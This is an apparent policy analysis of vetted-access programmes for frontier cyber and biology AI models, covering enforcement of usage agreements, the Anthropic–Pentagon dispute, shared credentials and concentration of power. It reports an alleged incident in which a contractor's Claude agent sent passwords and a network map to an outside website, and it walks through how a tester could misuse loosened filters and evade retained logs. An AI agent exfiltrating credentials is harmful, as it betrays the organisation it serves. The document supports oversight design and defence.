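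A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert, who advocates open models, asks whether he had underestimated those risks. The timing is consistent with the head start ending in August or September. But these were disclosures rather than attacks, and defenders may have found many of the flaws because they were searching harder. Lambert sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

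The best closed models have moved well past Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If a developer restricts each new model, each release therefore begins a new head start. OpenAI first gave Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, so a lag of four to seven months would end its head start between early January and early April 2027.

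A new head start for defenders doesn't make up for flaws left unfixed during the last one. Defenders with Astra can find flaws that GLM-5.3 would miss, but an attacker with GLM-5.3 needs only one unpatched flaw that Mythos Preview could have found in April. In early November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers were still unpatched.

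## Whether usage agreements can be enforced

Every vetted user, unlike a thief, accepts a usage agreement, the contract that sets out what they may do. The agreement matters most where the filters are loosest. Anthropic's filters stopped none of its test runs with Red Team Access, so keeping an authorised mock attack from becoming a real one depends mostly on the contract and the monitoring behind it.

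A usage agreement restrains people only if the developer can detect a violation, identify who committed it, and impose a consequence that person wants to avoid.

### What members agree to

OpenAI publishes the terms of its biology programme on the application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. A customer may use the programme only for "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" research described in its approved application. Permitted work ranges from vaccine development to data analysis and regulatory paperwork. This range is so broad that OpenAI would struggle to show that a particular question about a virus fell outside it.

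Another term is much easier to enforce. The customer guarantees that its application is true and promises to report material changes, and a false answer is a material breach of the contract. If a customer's laboratory turns out not to exist, OpenAI can expel the customer without proving what it wanted to do with the model.

In cybersecurity, permission can be broader than the purpose for which it was granted. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email sent to a customer called Fintable on 2 September 2026, says the company adjusted its filters for the uses Fintable had described. But Anthropic did so by unblocking whole categories of work, such as basic penetration testing and red teaming. OpenAI forbids its trusted cyber users to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation.

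| Term | Can the developer see a breach? | Can it tell who is responsible? | Does the remedy deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Sometimes, if it keeps the prompts | The account, but not the user's intent | Mainly firms with a business to lose |
| Authorised targets | It may see the target, but not the owner's permission | Usually the account | Yes for a known firm, since the target's owner can also call the police |
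| No sharing | Extra accounts, yes; a borrowed login, rarely | Poorly, because two people look like one | Partly, because colleagues may lose access too |
| Security duties | Login settings, yes; background checks, no | The organisation | Weakly, until something goes wrong |
| Incident reporting | Only if somebody else reveals the incident | The organisation | Weakly, because a report may itself cost the member its access |
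| Data retention | Yes | The organisation | Yes, because the developer can withhold access until the member complies |
| Requests for documents | A refusal, yes; a forgery, not always | The organisation | Yes, if it needs the access |

Terms that software can check are the easiest to enforce. In its two higher tiers, Anthropic lets an organisation add only people from the team named in its application. If the organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the permission until it removes the extra people. But the software counts accounts, so it won't detect a colleague using someone else's login.

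The developer depends on the member's own staff to help enforce other terms. OpenAI asks biology customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders and a named person who oversees access. They must also tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or violation of the terms within 24 hours. As with misuse alerts sent to the customer, this works less well when the member's own researcher is at fault, because the organisation could lose its access if it reports the problem. A developer could reduce this problem by promising more lenient treatment to members that report promptly.

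A legal reporting deadline may not be enough either. US defence contractors must report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarises a WIRED investigation into a contractor who allegedly ran a personal Claude agent inside a Pentagon system for about two months. The agent appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. WIRED's sources said Accenture should have reported the incident within 72 hours. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit, and nobody has publicly established that the reporting rule applied. The case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether somebody has broken a reporting duty, although it didn't involve a vetted access programme.

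### Suspension, damages and criminal law

Suspension is the quickest remedy. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety or security, and Anthropic has similar discretion in its cyber programme. But the developer has to notice a problem first, and by then an attacker may already have copied the victim's files. The threat of suspension is also a stronger deterrent to a testing firm that has built its services around the model than to an impostor who never expected to keep the account.

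Recovering damages takes longer and requires a defendant with assets that a court can reach. An independent researcher may have little money, and a front company may disappear. The developer also has to show its own loss, but most of the harm falls on victims who have no contract with the customer.

OpenAI deals with part of this through an indemnity. If somebody breaks the terms using a biology customer's login and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer has to cover OpenAI's costs. This gives a wealthy company or university a good reason to supervise its staff. But the indemnity protects OpenAI more directly than it protects victims, and it exempts government bodies that can't legally agree to it.

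Criminal law applies mainly to the attack, and usually not to breaking an agreement with the company that supplied the tool. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorisation, whatever tool the attacker uses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not violated the Act when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use, even though he broke his department's rules. By the same reasoning, a vetted user who asks a model for forbidden help probably doesn't commit computer misuse against the developer. The user may still commit it against the target of an attack, and the developer's records could then help prosecutors prove it.

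### A tester who goes beyond the client's authorisation

Suppose a security firm has Red Team Access and Anthropic's approval to work for clients. An online shop hires the firm and signs a list of the servers the firm may test. During the test, one of the firm's testers notices a connection to a server that belongs to a payment company and isn't on the list. The tester asks Claude to find a flaw in that server and write an exploit, then uses it to get in. The server holds data on customers of many other shops.

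The tester has broken the agreement with the shop and probably the law, since the payment company never consented. The firm has also broken Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic approves client work only on code and systems the client owns or operates.

If Anthropic retains the data, it can see which account made the requests and when, what Claude wrote and, in many cases, the server's address. Its software may flag the activity and pass it to a human reviewer. But the reviewer sees a penetration testing firm attacking a server, which is what Anthropic gave the firm access to do. To tell whether the firm was allowed to attack that server, the reviewer would need the shop's signed list, which Anthropic doesn't ask for when the firm applies.

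Anthropic would next ask the firm for the list, and it could narrow the firm's access while it waits. If the server isn't on the list, Anthropic still has to decide whether the tester made a mistake. Many shops run payment pages under their own web address on another company's server, so a tester could honestly think the server belongs to the shop. A warning and better procedures might be enough for a mistake like that. If the firm has altered the list, Anthropic should expel it, and the payment company should hear about the intrusion so it can repair the damage.

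Without retention, Anthropic's automated filters still run, but the ones for this tier permit exploit development. If the payment company discovers the intrusion three weeks later and complains, Anthropic may be able to confirm that the firm had access, but it can't read what the tester asked for. It has to rely on the firm's own logs. Even with retention, a complaint after five weeks might come too late, because Anthropic normally keeps the data for only 30 days.

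Anthropic's retained records also fail to reveal the violation if the tester asks only for an exploit for a named program, then uses it against the payment company's server from another computer. They would contain the exploit but not the forbidden target.

If Anthropic had the list of targets in advance, it could spot the first version of this breach. To stop firms from falsely claiming permission, it could ask the owner to place a code on the server, as website owners already do to obtain security certificates. This would add work to every test and be awkward for tests meant to surprise the owner's security staff, but the extra work seems worthwhile for the tiers with the fewest filters.

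### The public record of enforcement

Anthropic's programme rules and OpenAI's biology terms give each company the power to remove a member, but neither document names a vetted user whom the company has suspended or sued, or gives the number of such users. The bans Anthropic has described in detail, such as those against the Chinese espionage group in 2025, aren't examples of enforcement against vetted users, because nobody in that group had passed an access programme's checks.

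Without a published record of enforcement, outsiders can't tell whether vetted users rarely break the terms, developers rarely catch them, or developers deal with violations privately. A developer could publish how many users it suspended each year and why, without naming anyone. This would also help deter violations.

### Anthropic's terms and the Defense Department

A testing firm usually needs its AI supplier more than the supplier needs the firm. The US Defense Department (which the government now calls the Department of War) had much more bargaining power in its dispute with Anthropic over two restrictions on Claude.

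The dispute was about Claude Gov, a separate version of the model for government, whose terms were already looser than the public ones. The department could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these restrictions as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used Claude or enforce the policy by technical means. Software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the software couldn't intervene. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic might have found out only through a leak.

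The two sides argued over the terms of the agreement, not over a breach of it. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

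Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The department formally applied the label in early March, under two laws.

The department's argument was about reliability and authority. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, pointed out on CNBC that its suppliers include weapons developers, who can't use Claude to develop weapons (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). A democratic argument also supports this view, because voters can remove a government but not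 the head of an AI company.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the restrictions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that existing law wasn't written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department switch suppliers. This weakens the argument for blacklisting, because the department could have ended the contract without punishing the company.

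Two courts reached opposite results:

- **California, 27 August.** Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which it wrote after taking two of the three actions in dispute. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.
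- **Washington, D.C., 25 September.** A federal appeals court upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered authorised.

The results differ partly because the cases involve different laws. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion column, explains that the law in the California case covers adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate it. The appeals court therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic had bad motives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026),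 a law firm's analysis, notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory issue updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

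The second ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, but doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. The request was apparently still pending in early December.

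Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for the uses Anthropic refuses to support. But Anthropic was refusing to supply, which is easier than enforcing a promise after delivery. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns, so the refusal may only have changed which company's model the Pentagon uses.

The refusal was also risky. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. CNBC reported that the company went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A company that size could survive such losses, but a smaller developer might have had to give in.

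The appeals court's reasoning also makes enforcement harder. A government customer can ignore a restriction that exists only on paper, so a developer would want to build important ones into the model. Yet the majority counted the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as part of the risk. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The wording is partisan, but the concern also applies to vetted access. A government team with loosened filters might still find some requests blocked, and its department could call those blocks manipulation.

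A developer has more bargaining power when it offers something its competitors lack. Judge Lin noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in August, even while it was defending the blacklisting. That advantage lasts until another company offers a comparable model on easier terms.

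## Who should do the vetting

Different organizations can write the entry rules, judge the applicants and monitor what they do afterwards. A professional body or a government may have better access than the developer to the documents and background information needed to check an applicant. Catching misuse requires seeing what users do with the model, and usually only the developer can see that.

There are four main ways to divide the work. Each developer can vet its own customers, as it mostly does today. Developers can keep separate programmes but agree on common standards and share lists of people they have excluded. An accredited outside body can check applicants and issue a credential that several developers accept. Or a government agency can license users, and developers can admit only licence holders.

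| Test | Each developer alone | Shared standards and lists | Accredited body | Government licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to intelligence | Public records and its own logs | Also what other developers have seen | Professional records, plus police or security checks if a government helps | Criminal, immigration and intelligence files |
| Incentive | Earns money by admitting, but may want to keep out a competitor | The same, plus a temptation to copy whoever refused first | Depends on who pays its fees | Officials take the blame for a bad admission |
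| Consistency | Low | Better for exclusions than for admissions | High for entry checks | High within one country |
| Privacy | Every developer collects the documents | Accusations pass between companies | One body holds the documents | The state learns who uses the models |
| Speed | Days to weeks | Much the same | Slow once, then fast | Probably slowest |
| Appeal | At the company's discretion | Needs somebody to run it | Can be a condition of accreditation | Possible by law, but the evidence may be secret |
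| Liability for mistakes | The developer, within its contract | Unclear | The body, if it is insured | Hard to recover damages from a state |
| Foreign applicants | The company chooses, under pressure from its government | One company's suspicion can spread abroad | Can recognise foreign accreditors | Likely to favour residents |

The developer has mixed incentives because it earns money from each customer but competes with some applicants. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security tools, and both decide whether other security companies get their strongest models. Partly because of this conflict, *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that an independent body could accredit cyber experts instead. That body would also have a conflict if it were paid only for successful applications, so it should charge the same fee whether the applicant passes or fails.

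Officials have more reason to refuse access than to approve it. An attack by somebody they licensed would be a scandal, while few people would notice a hospital that never got the tool. Secrecy makes this harder to correct, because a rejected organisation can't argue that it meets criteria it has never seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the June executive order gives "trusted partners" early access to new models but sets no public criteria for who qualifies. It recommends that the standards agency NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it.

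Foreign applicants can also fare badly when a company decides. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper on what these models mean for Africa, noted in June that no African organisation belonged to the vetted group for Mythos and that no African government could change this. Anthropic has since opened its lower tiers to applications, but an American company still writes the criteria that African applicants must meet.

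### FBI checks on people who handle pathogens

For more than twenty years, the United States has licensed individuals to do dangerous biological work. The Federal Select Agent Program controls access to listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax bacteria. A laboratory has to register, and it can't let anyone handle these materials until the government has approved that person.

The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) explains the vetting process. The applicant submits a form and fingerprints. FBI analysts search criminal, immigration and national security databases, as well as mental health records from the military and the Department of Veterans Affairs. They decide whether the law bars the applicant, and the health or agriculture department then grants or denies access.

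The law disqualifies, among others:

- anyone convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- unlawful drug users, including people who used marijuana in the past year in a state where it is legal;
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
- nationals of countries that the US government lists as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents;
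- anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

No AI developer could run most of these searches or easily match the monitoring that follows approval. In July 2024 the FBI was continuously monitoring 10,736 people at 264 institutions, through a system that automatically reports if any of them is arrested. A developer that checks a tester's record only once won't learn of a later arrest.

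By then the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about 0.6%. The share of individuals restricted was higher, because the total includes renewals. The figure may be low because the rules deter people who would fail, or because employers screen them out before applying. It doesn't measure how many dangerous people got through, because somebody who has never come to the authorities' attention can pass. For the most dangerous agents, CDC guidance therefore also requires the employer to assess each person's suitability before access and to keep doing so afterwards.

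Fixed rules like these are consistent and easy to appeal, since an applicant can show that a record is wrong. The Justice Department's Inspector General found in an early review that the FBI had set up an appeals process for people it had restricted. But some of the rules would work poorly for models that can hack. A security researcher with an old conviction for computer crime may now be a respected defender. It would also be hard to justify searching the mental health records of somebody who wants to test a company's website.

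The scheme would need major changes to work for a worldwide service, because applicants must be physically in the United States. Even within the country, approval is only partly portable, since someone with a current assessment on file does not need to send new fingerprints but must still submit the form.

### How Britain accredits penetration testers

Britain's CHECK scheme covers people who do much the same work as Anthropic's Red Team users. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cyber defence agency, approves companies to test the security of government departments, public bodies and critical infrastructure. Other organisations can hire whichever testers they like.

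Several bodies share the vetting. The NCSC checks the company's finances and security, and whether it or its officers have criminal convictions. The government handles security clearance for every tester. The UK Cyber Security Council awards professional titles, which require candidates to pass recognised exams every three years, according to CREST, an accreditation body for security testers. *The CHECK Scheme and Professional Titles* (2025), from another exam provider, The Cyber Scheme, adds that a company must certify the systems that hold customers' data and submit two recent test reports written by its proposed team leader.

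This division makes sense because examiners can judge skill but have no access to intelligence files, and the vetting officers who can read those files may not be able to judge a test report. The customer must still agree what the testers may attack in each job. CHECK status does not give a company a general right to break into systems, and an AI credential should not either.

The scheme also shows how slowly credentials change. In November 2024, NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced approved exams with the council's titles. Team leaders needed a title by 31 March 2025. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*, other testers had until 31 March 2026, and anyone without a title after that date had to stop CHECK work until they registered. A developer may release several stronger models in that time.

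Foreign testers face the same difficulty as under the American scheme, because British security clearance normally requires several years of residence. An international credential would need accreditors in many countries that trust one another's checks. Anthropic already accepts a testing accreditation as evidence for its Red Team tier, but it still reviews applications itself.

### A credential that several developers accept

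Delegated vetting for AI could combine these elements. Suppose that a tester at a security firm wants to use models from both OpenAI and Anthropic:

1. **Issue.** An accredited body checks the tester's identity, employer, skills and, where the law allows, criminal record. It gives the tester a digitally signed credential.
2. **Scope.** The credential states what it covers, for example authorised penetration testing for this employer until June 2027. It is no use for biology, and it lapses if the tester changes jobs.
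3. **Check.** Each developer's software verifies the signature and consults a list of cancelled credentials. The developer doesn't need a copy of the passport. It decides for itself which models and tasks the credential unlocks.
4. **Revocation.** A developer that sees misuse suspends its own account immediately and sends the evidence to the issuer. The issuer can suspend the credential everywhere for a few days while it investigates, then restore or cancel it.

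The time limit on suspensions matters because a developer could otherwise shut a competitor's customer out of every model with one complaint. Privacy depends on how developers check for cancelled credentials in the third step. If they ask the issuer about each user, the issuer learns which models everyone uses, which developers can avoid by downloading the whole list of cancelled credentials and searching it themselves.

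In biology, universities and companies could do the checking. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that researchers apply for AI design tools through their institution, which vouches for them and for the work. The developer keeps a list of trusted institutions, and one that repeatedly vouches for problem users can lose access for all its researchers. This gives institutions a strong reason to be careful, but it may make them too careful. A university's lawyers may decide that sponsoring an unaffiliated scientist isn't worth the risk. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, but it may show only that the person lives somewhere with few laboratories.

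*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out the checks for NTI's managed-access proposal. Above the lowest level of risk, users need an institutional email address or similar proof of affiliation. The next level adds identification and evidence of scientific work, and for the riskiest tools somebody verifies the project, for instance by contacting a colleague. A shared platform could vet users for academic developers who lack the staff to do it. Experts interviewed for the paper warned that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions. They also thought a platform run by the US government could put off foreign users, and that some scientists might withhold their names for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

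Relying on one credential also changes who suffers from mistakes. Suppose two developers each stop 90% of impostors and wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants, and their errors are independent. An impostor who applies to both has a 19% chance of getting into at least one. If both developers rely on a shared credential of the same accuracy, the chance is 10%, but an impostor who gets the credential can use both models. With five developers, the chance is 41% with separate checks and 10% with a shared credential.

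Honest applicants fare worse under the shared credential. It would shut out one in 20, whereas two separate programmes would both reject only one in 400. Real programmes ask for similar documents and so make similar mistakes, which narrows both gaps. Even so, a shared credential needs a much better appeals process than a single company's programme does. Rejected applicants and people on shared exclusion lists should get reasons, a fresh reviewer and a deadline for the review. If the reason is secret, a security-cleared reviewer could examine it for the applicant. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to whoever runs the system, which is a serious omission in a plan that includes shared exclusion lists.

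Liability could follow the division of work. The issuer would be liable for careless checks on the applicant, and the developer for ignoring misuse that it could see. The issuer would need insurance, because a small accreditation body couldn't pay the damages from an attack on a hospital.

### One refusal, four outcomes

Suppose a three-person testing firm in Nairobi applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access. It has two certified testers and a good client reference, but its business registration is eleven months old and Anthropic requires a year. Anthropic refuses, and the firm applies to OpenAI for Daybreak Red. A second firm also applies for Daybreak Red, after Anthropic refuses it because its client reference was forged.

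If each developer vets alone, OpenAI won't know that either firm was refused elsewhere. The honest firm gets a fair second hearing, but the dishonest one can also try again with a better forgery.

The effect of a shared list depends on what the developers put on it. If it records every refusal, OpenAI's staff may turn the honest firm away to be safe, which would shut it out of the whole industry over a missing month of registration. If it records only proven deception and serious misuse, the honest firm's refusal stays private and OpenAI still learns about the forgery. The narrow list is better. Each entry should also give the reason and an expiry date, and OpenAI should still make its own decision.

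An accredited body would tell the honest firm to come back in a month, and both developers could then accept the credential it issued. It would also reject the forger once on behalf of every developer. A government licence would work in much the same way for a domestic firm, but the firm in Nairobi might not be able to apply. If it did apply and American officials refused it because of secret intelligence, neither developer could give it access, and the firm might never learn why.

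### Antitrust and data protection

Developers compete with one another, so an agreement to refuse the same customer can look like a boycott. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange made its members cut their direct wires to two Texas securities dealers and wouldn't say why. The US Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law, largely because the dealers had no notice or hearing. In 1985 the court said that the lack of a hearing doesn't by itself make an exclusion illegal, but a fair procedure is still a sensible precaution.

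Sharing technical information carries less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies supports sharing threat signatures and defensive measures, as distinct from sensitive information about prices, customers or plans. A refused applicant's name is customer information, so the statement gives developers little protection if they share it. They could describe a narrow list of these names to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging".

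Congress may provide an exemption anyway. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, among other dangers. That could plausibly cover sharing information about the forger, but probably not about the firm with the recent registration. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its current safety talks with competitors, but companies still risk being sued. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements and concerns the pace of development, not customer lists. The accusation isn't proof of wrongdoing,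 but it will make company lawyers cautious.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, already have a channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, under an agreement they signed in March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* says this may include information about potential threat actors. That description covers a banned attacker but not somebody who merely lacks a document.

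Personal data brings further duties. The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* covers personal data in the group's information-sharing. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can generally see what a company holds about them and have errors corrected. The regulation also restricts private records of criminal offences, which might include a note that somebody forged a reference. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing an automated score can count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. By the same logic, a developer that automatically rejects everyone on a shared list could face legal limits in Europe. Having a person review each match would reduce that risk and identify applicants who merely share a name with someone on the list.

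### The reply for company-run vetting

An outside body reviews an applicant about once a year, while the developer can see every request unless the customer has zero data retention. Feldman and colleagues accept this and want developers to keep monitoring even when institutions do the vetting. In their example, a researcher who says they study mitochondria starts designing proteins that resemble those of a flu virus. The university that vouched for the researcher would probably never know, but the developer could notice the mismatch and stop the session within minutes.

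Speed matters even more in hacking, because an automated attack could be over before an accreditor responded. Feldman and colleagues want a person to review each case before the developer suspends anyone. That is reasonable for a slow research project, but it would take too long during a break-in. Software should be able to freeze the account immediately, as long as someone reviews the freeze soon afterwards.

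A developer also knows what its newest model can do and can tighten the entry rules on the day of release, whereas the change to CHECK's qualifications took well over a year.

These are strong reasons to let developers suspend users and set the requirements for each tier, but much weaker reasons to let them do all the background checks, since a user's requests don't reveal who owns their company or whether an intelligence service employs them. An outside credential could cover facts that change slowly, such as identity, skill and criminal record, and leave each developer free to change what the credential unlocks. For the few tiers with almost no filters, a government could add what it knows about the applicant, as in Anthropic's joint reviews, but it should have to follow a written standard and let applicants appeal.

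## Whether privileged access concentrates power

Whoever runs an access programme decides who gets a tool that others are denied. A developer could use that position to favour some companies over their competitors, and governments with access could gain an advantage over those without it. A few people at the top of a company or a state could also keep the strongest capabilities for themselves and use them against domestic opponents. Companies and countries were already arguing about unequal access in 2026. Taking over a country from within would probably require much stronger AI than today's, so concern about it rests mainly on argument rather than evidence.

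### AI companies as kingmakers

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, so organisations that wanted Claude Mythos Preview had to persuade the company to let them in. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic. Axios argued that security firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, but that access to models now matters too.

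The lobbying shows how much organisations valued the model, but not that Anthropic rewarded the most persistent ones. Still, a large company with a policy team could make its case more easily than a small one. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and few start-ups have code that important. This was a sensible way to protect the public, but it also gave established companies a lead over newer competitors.

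Some members used their place in Glasswing as advertising. According to IT Brief UK, George Kurtz, who runs CrowdStrike, said that Anthropic had chosen his company as a founding member because more capable AI needs more security. Akamai, which sells network and security services, also publicised its membership. The companies evidently thought this would impress customers, but no published figures appear to show that it won them any. Finding out would require comparing admitted companies with similar ones that Anthropic left out.

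Madhavi Singh sets out the competition concerns in *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the 'AI Avengers'* (2026), an opinion article for ProMarket. Google could secure its browser before smaller browser makers could test theirs, and CrowdStrike got access to a model that smaller security firms did not have. Project members also planned to share information and working methods, which could become industry standards that outsiders struggle to meet. Singh warns that this could amount to a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can break US antitrust law.

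A joint refusal would be hard to prove if Anthropic alone picked the members, because American law generally lets a single company choose its customers. Singh offers no evidence that the members chose one another, and nobody appears to have filed a competition complaint over Glasswing.

A harder problem is that some of the companies given access also had business ties to Anthropic. Once members had used up their free credits, Anthropic planned to charge them $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated. Members could buy access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all launch partners. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. There is an innocent explanation for including these three companies, since they maintain software that much of the world depends on. Google also competes with Anthropic,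 so Anthropic was not simply shutting out rivals. But without published criteria, an excluded company couldn't tell whether it had failed a security test or lacked a business relationship.

Competition between developers limits this power. OpenAI offered its own restricted cyber model a week after Glasswing began, and Anthropic opened its tiers to applications in October. A security firm that Anthropic turned away in April could therefore soon try OpenAI, and could apply to Anthropic under published rules six months later. A six-month delay can still matter in a business where customers often sign contracts for several years, but it does not give the firms admitted first a lasting monopoly. The danger would be greater if one developer stayed far ahead.

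### Countries with access and countries without

Anthropic publicly named only 12 of Glasswing's first members (Kanchwala, 2026, *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*), so the early record of government access comes mostly from the press. By 20 April the NSA was using Mythos Preview, and British intelligence services had access through the AI Security Institute, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. On 21 April, according to Tech Brew, Axios reported that CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, had no access.

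This is a gap within one government. The NSA both spies on foreign networks and defends American ones, while CISA's job is to protect services such as power and water. If the purpose was to give defenders a head start, CISA had at least as strong a claim to access as the NSA.

Allies got access next. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, the Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Ten days later the US government barred foreigners from the newer Mythos 5, and ENISA did not get that model until September. By late 2026 OpenAI was also supplying cyber models to NATO, ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry that protects civilian infrastructure. NATO's use has been heavy, at up to 300 billion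 tokens in a month, but that doesn't show how much safer its networks are.

Countries outside these alliances had less influence. India was still seeking access to Mythos in the spring, and in June no African organisation belonged to Glasswing. Even close allies had to wait, and ENISA spent months asking OpenAI for its models. Anthropic's lower tiers now take applications from abroad, but this helps a bank in Lagos more than Nigeria's government, because Anthropic is more cautious about intelligence agencies, the military and police.

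How much a state gains depends on what it does with the model. Fixes to widely used software help every country, but repairs to one government's own networks don't. Offensive use can leave other countries worse off. Officials told The New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An agency that finds a useful flaw in a rival's network has a reason to keep it secret, which leaves everyone else using the same software at risk.

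Restricted access doesn't keep powerful rivals behind for long. China has its own developers, and it took less than six months for a Chinese open-weight model to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Any country can download that model, but stronger models have since appeared, and a poor country may lack the computers and staff to run it. Countries with neither a leading AI company nor an ally that has one are therefore more likely to stay behind.

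Access also creates dependence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute. They got it back when the administration lifted its restrictions. A foreign agency in the same position would have far less influence in Washington.

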